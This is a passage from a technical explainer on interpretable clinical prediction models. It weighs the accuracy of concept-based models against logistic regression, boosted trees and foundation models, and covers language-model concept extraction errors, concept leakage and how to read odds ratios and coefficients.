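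A doctor can't tell what to treat from either a SHAP value or a model coefficient. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* warns against reading SHAP values as causes, and the asthma example shows that the same caution applies to coefficients.

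## How much accuracy do concepts cost?

The main reason to keep an opaque score and explain it afterwards is to avoid losing accuracy. A concept-based model can lose accuracy because it uses only the answers to its questions, not the rest of the record, and because it usually combines those answers in a weighted sum, which can't represent every pattern.

People often confuse three comparisons that seem to measure the loss:

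- Comparing simple and complex models on the same inputs measures the cost of the weighted sum.
- Comparing concepts with the whole note, image or record measures the cost of ignoring everything else.
- Comparing a new concept-based model with an older simple score measures neither, because both are simple.

### Simple and complex models with the same inputs

A 2019 review of clinical prediction research by Christodoulou and colleagues found that machine learning did not significantly improve on logistic regression. Later summaries disagree. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), which draws on 30 reviews and studies, gives typical results of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosted trees. But *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of stroke models, found an average AUC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81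 for machine learning, with the machine-learning results ranging from 0.65 to 0.98. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events*, a meta-analysis of predictions after a heart attack, found that complex models did very well on training data but scored 0.76 on validation data, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression.

These averages mix studies with different diseases, inputs and numbers of patients, so they can't show which kind of model is better. A fairer comparison gives both kinds the same patients and inputs.

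Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*, predicted which of 3,243 patients taken off a ventilator would need it again or die within seven days, which happened to 20%. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, predicted seven outcomes from more than 260 facts about intensive-care patients, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) reports averages over a collection of health datasets.

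| Outcome | Study | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure after leaving the ventilator | Chaiken and colleagues | 0.752 | 0.671 |
| Death in the hospital | *REACT-LLM* | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Readmission within 30 days | *REACT-LLM* | 0.733 | 0.686 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | *REACT-LLM* | 0.688 | 0.731 |
| Average over health datasets | *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* | 0.857 | 0.854 |

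Neither kind of model consistently performs better. In the ventilator study, the trees did better than logistic regression on the training patients (0.782 against 0.712) but worse on new ones, which suggests that the trees had learned chance patterns. The *REACT-LLM* figures come from a test set of only 600 patients and models with default settings, so some of those differences may be due to chance or poor tuning.

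A logistic regression with 260 inputs is still much harder to read than a list of ten concepts. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian, Rudin and colleagues (2023) tested how short a model can be. They used data from 30,238 intensive-care patients to train a program that builds scorecards for predicting death in the hospital. The scorecards give points for ranges of each measurement, such as a heart rate above 119. The AUC was 0.813 with 10 variables, 0.836 with 15 and 0.858 with 40, and it rose little after about 30. Random forests scored highest, but they used about a million parameters, while the scorecards used at most 82. The researchers describe their scorecards as comparable in accuracy to the complex models, including boosted trees.

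Complex models can also help a team choose inputs for a simple one. In *Temporal Generalizability of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium*, a logistic regression used eight variables that had all ranked near the top in boosted trees or in LASSO, a regression method that drops weak inputs. Its AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88 were similar to those of models that used all the available data, and its probabilities were more accurate than those of the boosted trees.

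### Newer opaque models

Tabular foundation models, a newer alternative to logistic regression, are large neural networks trained in advance, often on millions of simulated tables. A hospital gives the network a table of past patients and their outcomes, and the network predicts the risk for new patients without further training. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, the foundation model TabPFN v2.6 had an average AUC of 0.870, which is 0.013 above logistic regression. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, 2026) describes boosted trees as still highly competitive, but in its tests even a cut-down version of the foundation model TabFM outperformed tuned boosted trees.

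A higher AUC doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) compared the calibration of three recent foundation models with that of a penalized logistic regression in 48 main scenarios, using simulated patients whose true risks are known. Depending on the model, the calibration error was about the same as for logistic regression in 40 to 44 scenarios and smaller in two to four. All the improvements were in scenarios with 200 patients and an outcome rate of 3%, or about six cases. One foundation model, TabICLv2, had a larger error in four scenarios, all with 3,000 patients and the same outcome rate.

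Ebrahim counted small differences as ties. In 12 of the 48 scenarios, even a perfect model could only have tied with logistic regression, so the many ties don't rule out a modest benefit. In 1,000 further scenarios with randomly chosen settings, the foundation models were clearly better in 25% to 38% and clearly worse in none. They did best with few patients and many inputs.

General-purpose language models did much worse. *REACT-LLM* tested 15 of them by describing each patient in words and asking for a prediction. On one of its two datasets, the best had an AUC of 0.870 for predicting death in the hospital, compared with 0.909 for boosted trees. For readmission, the best reached 0.523, barely better than guessing. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026) also found that prompted language models were poor at predicting which heart failure patients would die in the short term.

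The comparison in *REACT-LLM* was uneven because the conventional models were trained on 6,600 patients with known outcomes, while the language models were trained on none. The language models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. In any case, BC-LLM and HACHI use a language model only to propose and answer questions, not to predict outcomes.

### Concepts and the rest of the record

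*ClinStructor* (2025) comes closest to isolating how much accuracy a model loses when information is left out. A large language model wrote 50 questions and answered them from patients' admission notes. The researchers then trained smaller language models to predict death, either from the 50 answers or from the full notes. They tested two question-writing models with four smaller models each, and the full notes gave higher scores in all eight comparisons, by 0.013 to 0.043. For one question writer, the best scores were 0.860 with the answers and 0.889 with the notes. For the other, they were 0.869 and 0.882.

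So 50 answers preserved most of the predictive information in the notes. A language model made the final prediction from those answers, so a weighted sum of them might have lost more accuracy. But some of the lost accuracy may have come from leaks in the full notes, which a clinician would want to remove.

*Tree-of-Evidence* (2026) reports a gap of similar size. A model with 24 hard concepts predicted hospital deaths with an AUC of 0.775, while a method that picks out five pieces of evidence from the raw record reached 0.800. The concept model did better on AUPRC, which puts more weight on whether the patients with the highest scores die.

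A study of prostate cancer had the opposite result. Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, predicted whether the cancer would return within five years of treatment. They started with basic facts such as age and the highest blood level of PSA, a prostate cancer marker, and added information from the notes in several ways:

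| Inputs to the logistic regression | AUC |
|---|---|
| Basic facts only | 0.691 |
| Plus features that clinicians defined and extracted | 0.771 |
| Plus the same features, extracted by a language model | 0.732 |
| Plus features that language models chose and extracted themselves | 0.761 |

The team also tried 14 ways of turning the whole text into numbers, from word counts to neural networks' internal representations. None improved on the basic facts. The clinicians' features were detailed, including the percentage of each biopsy sample that contained cancer, and took oncologists and data scientists about a year to produce.

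But the study had only 147 patients, and the cancer returned in 11. Each of those 11 accounts for about 0.09 of the AUC, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom could cancel the largest gain in the table. The researchers repeated the analysis with 50 random splits, which shows how much the results depend on the split but doesn't add patients. They acknowledge that the whole-text methods might do better with more data.

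Chaiken and colleagues also took concepts from notes, this time written by respiratory therapists. A language model extracted details such as the strength of the patient's cough and the amount of sputum. Adding these to a logistic regression that already used vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses raised the AUC from 0.729 to 0.749. The confidence intervals overlap widely, but the gain disappeared when the team shuffled the note features, which is some evidence that it was real. No model in the study made predictions directly from the text of the notes, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by reducing them to concepts.

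### A large gap for a heart-rhythm risk

Deep learning clearly outperformed a readable model in Simon, Trinkley and colleagues' *Interpretable Machine Learning Prediction of Drug-Induced QT Prolongation* (2022), which used records from 35,639 hospital patients taking drugs that can lengthen the QT interval. This interval is the time the heart takes to contract and recharge, and lengthening it can cause dangerous rhythms. The neural network used more than 10,000 diagnoses and medications and had an AUC of 0.776, compared with 0.636 for the readable model.

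The readable model was much cruder than necessary. It sorted patients into four groups by diagnosis and counted each patient's high-risk drugs. An earlier diagnosis of long-QT syndrome was one of the inputs most strongly associated with the outcome, but the model didn't treat it as a separate concept. A weighted sum of 15 well-chosen concepts would have been a fairer test of how accurate a readable model can be.

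Some of the network's extra accuracy may also have come from signs that doctors were already worried. Potassium chloride and magnesium were among the medications most associated with a long QT interval, and Simon and colleagues think doctors probably gave them to treat or prevent it. That part of the accuracy may be useless for an early warning, as with the antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis score.

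### When to expect a gap

A concept-based model will lose accuracy if the record contains a useful signal that nobody has named, such as the one in the blood tests that helped a model distinguish *Candida* infections from bacterial ones. Longer lists of concepts can recover some of the loss, as the rising AUCs of Zhu and colleagues' scorecards show, but a list of 40 takes longer to check than a list of ten.

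Interactions can cause an accuracy gap even when the list includes every relevant concept. Suppose, to simplify, that a diuretic lowers a patient's potassium and a supplement raises it, so that either one alone is dangerous but the two together balance out. A weighted sum can't represent this, because if each raises the risk when taken alone, the sum must be highest for patients who take both. A clinician who knows about the interaction can fix this by adding the question "Does the patient take exactly one of the two?", but the model will still leave out interactions that nobody knows about.

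Cannistraci and Vogt ran experiments that fit this explanation. They replaced most of the layers in tabular foundation models with a single linear calculation. Replacing half of the layers lowered the median AUC by at most 0.002, which suggests that most tables don't need much complexity. When they kept only one layer, the largest average loss for most of the models was 0.128, on a dataset whose outcome follows a logical rule. The loss also tended to be greater on larger datasets.

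Large samples favor complex models because there are enough patients to distinguish real interactions from chance. With small samples, a short list of sensible concepts is often safer, as in the prostate study. The accuracy gap between complex and simple models also narrows when the outcome is noisy. Readmission, for example, depends partly on what happens at home after the patient leaves, which no model can learn from a record that omits it. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* calls this a task's information limit and suggests that increasingly complex models often approach the same limit.

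### New models and older scores

Zhu and colleagues' scorecards also outperformed older intensive-care scores. With 15 variables, the scorecard had an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.795 for SAPS II, a standard score that uses 17. But the scorecard was trained on patients from the same database used for this comparison. On patients from other hospitals, its advantage fell from 0.041 to 0.015. SAPS II had also become badly calibrated, predicting about twice as many deaths as occurred in the first database. A new score can therefore do better partly because it is newer and was trained on patients more like those it is tested on.

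Similarly, HACHI's case studies don't measure how much accuracy it lost by reducing the whole note to five or ten answers. Its main competitors were PECARN, the Kheterpal score and one-time lists of risk factors, which are all simple models too. Beating them shows that HACHI chose useful questions. In the kidney study, nonlinear models did no better than HACHI's weighted sum, which suggests that combining the answers this way lost little accuracy.

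### What a gap of 0.02 means for 1,000 patients

Several of the gaps above are close to 0.02. To see what that could mean in practice, suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients will have the outcome, and the hospital sends alerts for the patients with the highest scores. Suppose also that the scores of patients with and without the outcome follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.73 then means that the centers of the two curves are 0.87 standard deviations apart, and an AUC of 0.75 means that they are 0.95 apart. The number of patients each model catches depends on how many alerts the staff can handle:

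| Alerts | Caught with an AUC of 0.73 | Caught with an AUC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 54 |
| 200 | 85 | 89 |
| 400 | 134 | 139 |

With 200 alerts, the more accurate model catches four or five more patients and sends that many fewer false alarms. The hospital could catch the same number with the less accurate model by sending about 16 more alerts. If an alert means an extra visit from a nurse, the additional alerts may be worth accepting for a model that staff can check. If an alert means a risky treatment, or if missing a patient is often fatal, the hospital may prefer the more accurate model.

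The gap looks larger when the hospital fixes the share of cases it wants to catch. Chaiken and colleagues calculated that, to catch 74.2% of ventilator failures, a model without the note features would raise false alarms for 40.0% of the other patients, compared with 34.1% for a model with them. For 800 patients without the outcome, that is 320 false alarms compared with 273, a reduction of 47. The bell curves would predict a reduction of only about 27, so the number of false alarms avoided by an AUC difference of 0.02 can depend on where the hospital sets its threshold.

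### Adding an unreadable side channel

Some researchers try to recover the lost accuracy by letting extra information bypass the concepts. Alongside the answers, the model receives a side channel of one or more unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the raw input. The network can use these numbers for whatever improves the prediction.

In the invented readmission model, Mrs. A has a sum of −0.2 and a risk of 45%. Suppose a side channel reads her notes and adds 0.9, raising the sum to 0.7 and the risk to 67%. A doctor can still check both answers and both coefficients, but can't tell why the risk rose by 22 percentage points.

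*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much a model depends on its side channel. Debot and Marra run the model once as usual and once with the side channel disconnected, so that it no longer carries information about the particular case. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of cases in which both versions make the same yes-or-no prediction. With a cutoff of 50%, Mrs. A would count against the score if disconnecting the side channel returned her risk to 45%. With 1,000 test cases, the paper's formula puts the true score within about four percentage points of the measured one at 95% confidence, although the paper's example mistakenly gives two.

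The researchers also used this idea in training by adding a penalty when the two versions disagree. A larger penalty makes the model rely more on its concepts but usually lowers its accuracy. They tested this method on celebrity photographs and pairs of handwritten digits, not on patients.

Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when the concepts contained everything they needed. The penalty could reduce this reliance with very little loss of accuracy. In a model that used a weighted sum to judge whether a celebrity was young, accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75% when the penalty was added. The penalty also shifted many of the largest weights from unnamed numbers to concepts such as gray hair.

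The task of adding two digits was harder. The concepts identified both digits, but a weighted sum of those concepts couldn't produce the right answer. Models that used a weighted sum could be accurate only by relying on the side channel, which supplied the missing combinations of concepts. The same would happen with the diuretic and the supplement.

The independence score could be misleading in medicine because many outcomes are rare. If a model flags 5% of patients with the side channel on and 5% with it off, the two versions can disagree on at most 10% of patients, so the score is at least 90% even if they flag entirely different people. A hospital would learn more by checking how many of the flagged patients are still flagged when the side channel is off.

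## Do extracted concepts mean what their names say?

A mismatch between a concept and its name is harder to notice than a side channel, which at least shows that part of the risk has no name. If a model lists "heart failure" with a coefficient of 1, a cardiologist will assume that a yes means the patient has heart failure. But the program that reads the record may have recorded the wrong answer (an extraction error), or the recorded value may also carry information about the outcome that is unrelated to heart failure (concept leakage).

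### How accurately language models read notes

Clinical registries pay trained abstractors to answer fixed questions from patients' records, a job much like concept extraction. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) compared a language model with pairs of experienced abstractors at several sites. The language model was right 89.6% of the time, while the two abstractors agreed on about 98% of questions. Among the 157 questions with at least 20 answers each, the language model's accuracy ranged from 12% to 100%. It made no mistakes on 61 of them but scored below 80% on 18. It did much better on whether a patient had taken a medicine or had a condition than on questions that needed clinical interpretation.

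The choice of language model matters too. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 16 models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients undergoing breast cancer screening or treatment. One small model got 50.4% right, only slightly better than a keyword search at 45.4%, while a model ten times its size got 94.8%. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with a chart review of 10,659 hospital patients in Calgary. The smallest model found 97% of the conditions, but only 40% of its positive answers were correct.

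Other results are more encouraging. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports 95% accuracy across six groups of conditions in sleep-clinic patients. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) compared 22 models using 2,416 reports on stroke and related procedures. The best model beat staff without clinical training on seven of eight variables and roughly matched junior medical students. People also make mistakes in the data that researchers use to judge accuracy. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports that a manual review of routine radiation oncology data found errors in about 7.5% of the values.

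Many of these studies tested open models from 2024 and 2025, which hospitals can run on their own computers. Newer models should misread fewer notes.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead when a condition is rare. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the language model Llama 3 to extract concepts from intensive-care records, and checked three of them against experts' labels:

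| Concept | Patients who have it | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Yes answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 34% | 69% | 92% | 53% |
| Pneumonia | 40% | 69% | 97% | 56% |
| Pancreatitis | 3% | 92% | 96% | 24% |

Pancreatitis has the highest accuracy and the least trustworthy yes. A program that answered no for every patient would have been 97% accurate.

The way the team combined answers may explain some of the false alarms. They split long documents into chunks, asked the question about each chunk, and recorded a yes if any answer was yes. If each chunk had a 5% chance of a false yes, a patient with ten chunks would have a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^10). Patients with longer records would then appear to have more conditions.

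### "Not mentioned" and "absent"

Narain and colleagues told the language model to answer no if the text didn't contain enough information. A no for heart failure could therefore mean that a doctor had ruled it out, or that nobody had looked for it or written it down. If an anesthesiologist asks every patient about heart failure, a note that doesn't mention it is good evidence that the patient doesn't have it, but the same omission in an emergency note about a sprained ankle is weak evidence because the doctor may not have asked about it.

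*Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested 17 language models on calculating the Charlson index, which adds up points for a patient's long-term conditions, from the diagnosis lists of 200 orthopedic patients. Between 22% and 32% of the discrepancies arose because the list was too incomplete to classify the patient, and a better language model couldn't recover the missing information.

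A team could record "not mentioned" as a third answer with its own coefficient. But that coefficient would partly measure how doctors write notes, as the question about the Glasgow Coma Scale did in the head-injury model, so it might not apply at a hospital where doctors write them differently.

### What errors do to a coefficient

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have heart failure. The outcome occurs in 30% of them and in 10% of the other 800. The true odds ratio is (0.30/0.70)/(0.10/0.90), or 3.86, and the coefficient is its logarithm, 1.35. Now suppose a language model extracts the concept with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so it misses 40 of the 200 patients and wrongly says yes for 40 of the 800:

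| Extracted answer | Have heart failure | Don't have it | Outcomes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 160 | 40 | 48 + 4 = 52 | 26% |
| No | 40 | 760 | 12 + 76 = 88 | 11% |

The odds ratio falls to (0.26/0.74)/(0.11/0.89), or 2.84, and the coefficient to 1.04. Heart failure looks less important than it is because each group now contains some patients who belong in the other. The language model still labels exactly 200 patients as having heart failure, so a team that checked only how common the concept was would miss the errors. With the error rates Narain and colleagues measured for heart failure, the same true risks would give an odds ratio of about 2.0 and a coefficient of about 0.7, roughly half the true value.

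The weaker coefficient is appropriate as long as the same language model keeps answering the question. Patients with an extracted yes do have a 26% risk on average, so the risk model can be well calibrated. But if a doctor finds one of the 40 missed patients and changes the answer to yes, the predicted risk rises from 11% to 26%, which is closer to, but still below, that patient's true risk of 30%.

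Errors can also make a coefficient too large. Suppose doctors write more about patients who are getting worse, so the language model detects 95% of heart failure cases among patients who go on to have the outcome but only 60% among those who don't. With specificity still at 95%, the odds ratio would be about 4.8 instead of the true 3.86. Accuracy sometimes depends on how ill patients are. In the Charlson study, it fell to between 34% and 56% in the sickest group, though those figures are for the whole index, so one wrong condition could make a patient's score wrong.

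### How a soft concept leaks

A soft concept can mislead even when its value would round to the correct answer. For example, an encoder might give a heart failure value of 0.02 to one patient without the condition and 0.2 to another, who has swollen legs from kidney disease. Both values round to 0, which is correct. But if the concept's coefficient is 4, the difference makes the second patient's odds about twice the first's (e^(4 × (0.2 − 0.02)) = e^0.72), and the screen shows heart failure as the reason.

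A value of 0.2 can accurately reflect uncertainty if about one in five patients given that value has heart failure. Leakage occurs when the value helps predict the outcome among patients with the same true heart failure status. In this example, the heart failure value gives the risk model information about kidney disease.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how training can encourage leakage. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so those two concepts can't distinguish them. But an encoder can learn to score fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs. The scores remain almost correct, and the predictor learns to tell the animals apart by comparing them.

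### Experiments with irrelevant and missing concepts

Leakage can happen even when nobody trains the encoder to predict the outcome. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false. The model was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

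The researchers used sequential training, so the encoder learned the concepts before they introduced the odd-or-even task. But its probabilities depended on how closely each image resembled a 4 or a 5, so they carried information about the image's shape. The second network used that information to tell odd digits from even ones.

In another test, the outcome occurred if at least two of three independent concepts were true, and the researchers gave the model only two of them. The true values of those two allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because when one is true and the other false, the outcome depends on the third. A jointly trained soft model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept values predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

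In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found something similar in the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained models with one of the ten concepts at a time. Predicting severity from the radiologists' value for that concept gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade. Jointly trained models with one concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 with all ten. A value labeled as a single bone spur evidently contained much of the information the network had extracted about the knee. Sequential and independent training gave errors much closer to those from the radiologists' values.

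Margeloiu and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients and similar methods to see which parts of bird photographs affected each concept. "Wing pattern" responded to the whole bird, and "leg color" didn't respond to the leg. They caution that these methods may not suit concept models, so this is weaker evidence than the X-ray errors.

Havasi and colleagues tested how leakage affects correction, using the records of 17,289 hospital patients. The models predicted an early warning score from 0 to 15 based on 22 concepts such as "mild fever" and "severe hypotension". When the team gave concept accuracy less weight in joint training, the share of cases with all 22 concepts correct fell from 38.7% to 32.1%, but the share with the correct score barely changed (48.0% and 47.9%). In a similar test on birds, one model identified the species correctly in 82% of photographs but got all 112 concepts right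 in only 0.1%.

Correcting the concepts then made the leaky patient models' predictions worse, because each correction erased the hidden information. Hard models improved with correction. The leaky models' decline contrasts with the knee results of Koh and colleagues, where correction usually helped. The early warning test is somewhat artificial, since the researchers computed the true concepts from vital signs and the concepts completely determine the score.

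Hard concepts leave much less room for leakage, since a yes or no can't express small differences. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy lost by using hard concepts by having the model predict them one after another, which let it learn, for example, that fur and scales don't occur together. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can reveal a lot about handwritten digits.

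In BC-LLM and HACHI, the language model answers the questions without seeing the outcomes, which removes the most direct cause of leakage. But both programs keep the questions whose extracted answers predict best. If the language model tends to answer yes to "heart failure" whenever a patient sounds very ill, its mistakes could make the question more predictive and therefore more likely to be kept.

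### Measuring leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy using the true concepts. In the digit test, that would be 69% − 50%, or 19 percentage points. The measure can miss leakage in a model that also makes many concept errors. It also can't detect leakage in the early warning test, because the true concepts give the score exactly and the best possible accuracy is therefore already 100%.

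Other measures look at each concept separately. They use mutual information, written I(a; b), which is how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) takes this approach. Narain and colleagues report one version, called concept-task leakage:

leakage of concept i = max{0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)}

Here ĉ_i is the model's value for the concept, c_i is the true value, y is the outcome, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. If the true value removes 10% of that uncertainty and the model's value removes 14%, the leakage is 0.04. A companion score measures how much extra information each concept's value carries about the other concepts.

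A hospital needs true answers to calculate either score, so clinicians would have to review a sample of charts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the problem begins with the usual training goal, which rewards a value for containing the concept but doesn't penalize it for containing anything else.

### A test on respiratory distress

Narain and colleagues tried to reduce leakage by adding concepts to the model's list. If the list omits pneumonia, joint training favors encoding signs of pneumonia in other values, such as a kidney score. Adding pneumonia to the list should weaken that tendency.

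The task was to look back at completed hospital stays and identify which patients had acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure that doctors often fail to record. The study used 1,953 intensive-care patients, and an expert clinician judged that 1,030 of them had ARDS. The basic model had 14 concepts, mostly scores for how badly the lungs, heart, kidneys and brain were working. The extended model added eight from the notes, including pneumonia, heart failure and fluid in both lungs.

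| Measure | 14 concepts | With 8 from the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Mutual information | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The notes clearly helped, but they helped other kinds of models about as much. For example, the AUC of an ordinary logistic regression rose from 0.65 to 0.78.

The evidence that leakage fell is weaker. Narain and colleagues cite the rise in mutual information, but their formula compares the predicted diagnosis with the true one, so the rise mostly shows again that the predictions improved. The scores designed to measure leakage gave mixed results. Averaged over the 14 original concepts, the extra information about other concepts fell from 0.015 to 0.010, while the extra information about ARDS rose from 0.012 to 0.020. Narain and colleagues treat this increase as immaterial, and all four values are small.

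One of the added concepts, whether the discharge summary gives an overall impression of ARDS, is also close to the diagnosis being predicted, and the expert who assigned the diagnoses had read the patients' notes too. The gain has other sources as well, since adding pneumonia alone raised the accuracy to 0.76, compared with 0.73 for the ARDS impression alone. But the result applies to finding past cases, not to warning doctors about new ones.

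The study also shows how readable concepts can expose extraction errors. The language model wrongly recorded a cardiac arrest for one patient, which led the risk model to miss ARDS, and correcting that concept fixed the diagnosis. The broader correction results are less convincing because the researchers corrected concepts only for patients whose diagnosis was already wrong, so any change that flipped the prediction counted as a success. In the basic model, inserting the average patient's values fixed 40 of 46 false positives, the same number as inserting the true values.

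### A defense of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model that predicts well has to get some information from outside the list.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the model that a user corrects. To encourage this, training sets every concept to its true value and penalizes any remaining errors in the final prediction. The model then learns to keep the extra information where corrections won't erase it.

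In the main test, the models identified bird species from 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed values got 73.3% right, compared with 47.6% for a strict model trained to avoid leakage. The model with unnamed values predicted the concepts about as well as the strict model and benefited more from corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the strict model's five largest, about the same as the overlap between two training runs of the strict model (4.5).

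This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin correction the way it did in the early warning test. The gain in accuracy may be much smaller in medicine, though. The researchers had removed four fifths of a list known to be complete, whereas 50 extracted answers in *ClinStructor* predicted almost as well as the full notes.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a leaky model's concepts only partly explain its predictions, but says the same is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. That isn't quite right for a weighted sum of hard concepts. Such a sum may predict the outcome poorly, but given the concept values, its weights fully explain the prediction.

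If a clinician accepted leakage, two patients with identical answers could have risks of 10% and 40%, and no one could say why. Correcting every concept wouldn't remove the unexplained part, because the training method preserves it. The clinician would also find it much harder to audit the model by reading it. The team that built the head-injury model found the earlier scan results because those results could reach the prediction only through a question about brain bleeds. With 500 unnamed values, the same information could have reached the prediction without appearing in any question. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a general problem with neural networks. That doesn't help a hospital that chose concepts to avoid this problem.

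If a hospital needs the extra accuracy, it could limit the named concepts to yes-or-no values and pass all other information through a side channel that clinicians can switch off.

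## How clinicians read concept coefficients, and where the reading goes wrong

A doctor can misread a coefficient even when the concept beside it means exactly what its name says. The final kidney-injury model from Feng and colleagues is short enough to show how this happens:

| Does the note mention... | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Patients with a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 1.05 | 2.86 | 13% |
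| Major or high-risk surgery | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Fast heartbeat or palpitations | 0.88 | 2.41 | 16% |
| Active systemic infection | 0.72 | 2.05 | 7% |
| Heart failure | 0.64 | 1.90 | 8% |
| Sleep apnea | 0.51 | 1.67 | 20% |
| Urgent or emergency surgery | 0.50 | 1.65 | 21% |
| Obesity | 0.39 | 1.48 | 32% |
| Hypertension | 0.31 | 1.36 | 54% |
| Minimally invasive surgery | −0.74 | 0.48 | 41% |

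To combine two answers, a doctor adds their coefficients or, equivalently, multiplies their odds ratios. Chronic kidney disease and major surgery together add 1.96 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^1.96, or about 7.1. The effect on the risk depends on the patient's other answers. Take two invented patients whose risks would be 3% and 20% if both of these answers were no:

| Risk if both answers are no | Odds | Odds × 7.1 | Risk if both answers are yes |
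|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.031 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.77 | 64% |

The same two answers therefore add 15 percentage points for one patient and 44 for the other.

### Correcting the starting value

The starting risks in this example are invented because the preprint lists the ten coefficients without b0, the starting value. Readers can use the coefficients to compare two patients but not to calculate anyone's risk. Even the fitted b0 would be wrong for real patients, because the team chose equal numbers of people with and without the injury.

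Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 operations, and 800 of them (8%) lead to kidney injury. Researchers keep all 800 injured patients and a random 800 of the other 9,200:

| Group | Injured | Not injured | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, with kidney disease | 150 | 690 | 18% |
| All patients, without kidney disease | 650 | 8,510 | 7% |
| Sample, with kidney disease | 150 | 60 | 71% |
| Sample, without kidney disease | 650 | 740 | 47% |

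The odds ratio is about 2.85 both among all patients and in the sample, so the coefficient is still usable. But the sample greatly overstates how common the injury is, and it lowers the risk ratio from 2.5 to 1.5. That is why *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* warns that most studies of this kind can't measure risk ratios.

Keeping only one in 11.5 of the uninjured patients multiplies the odds by 11.5 for every kind of patient. On the log-odds scale this adds ln(11.5), or 2.44, to everyone's sum, and the regression absorbs it into b0. The hospital can undo it by subtracting 2.44. If r is the true rate of the outcome, the general correction is

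corrected b0 = fitted b0 − ln[(cases in sample / controls in sample) × (1 − r) / r]

The corrected risk depends heavily on r, the hospital's injury rate. If the uncorrected model gives a patient a risk of 80%, the true risk is about 8% where r is 2%, 26% where it is 8%, and 57% where it is 25%. The hospital should estimate r from patients like those in the study, which included only people with creatinine tests before and after surgery. It can then check the corrected model on consecutive patients by comparing the average predicted risk with the share who are injured.

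### Odds ratios mistaken for risk ratios

A doctor who sees an odds ratio of 2.86 may conclude that kidney disease makes the injury 2.86 times as likely. That would be true of a risk ratio. If p is the risk when the answer is no, the conversion is

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p + p × odds ratio)

When the starting risk p is close to zero, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost equal. For kidney disease, the risk ratio falls from 2.7 at a starting risk of 3% to 2.1 at 20% and 1.5 at 50%. In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) warn that an odds ratio can substantially overstate the risk ratio once the outcome affects more than 10% of patients.

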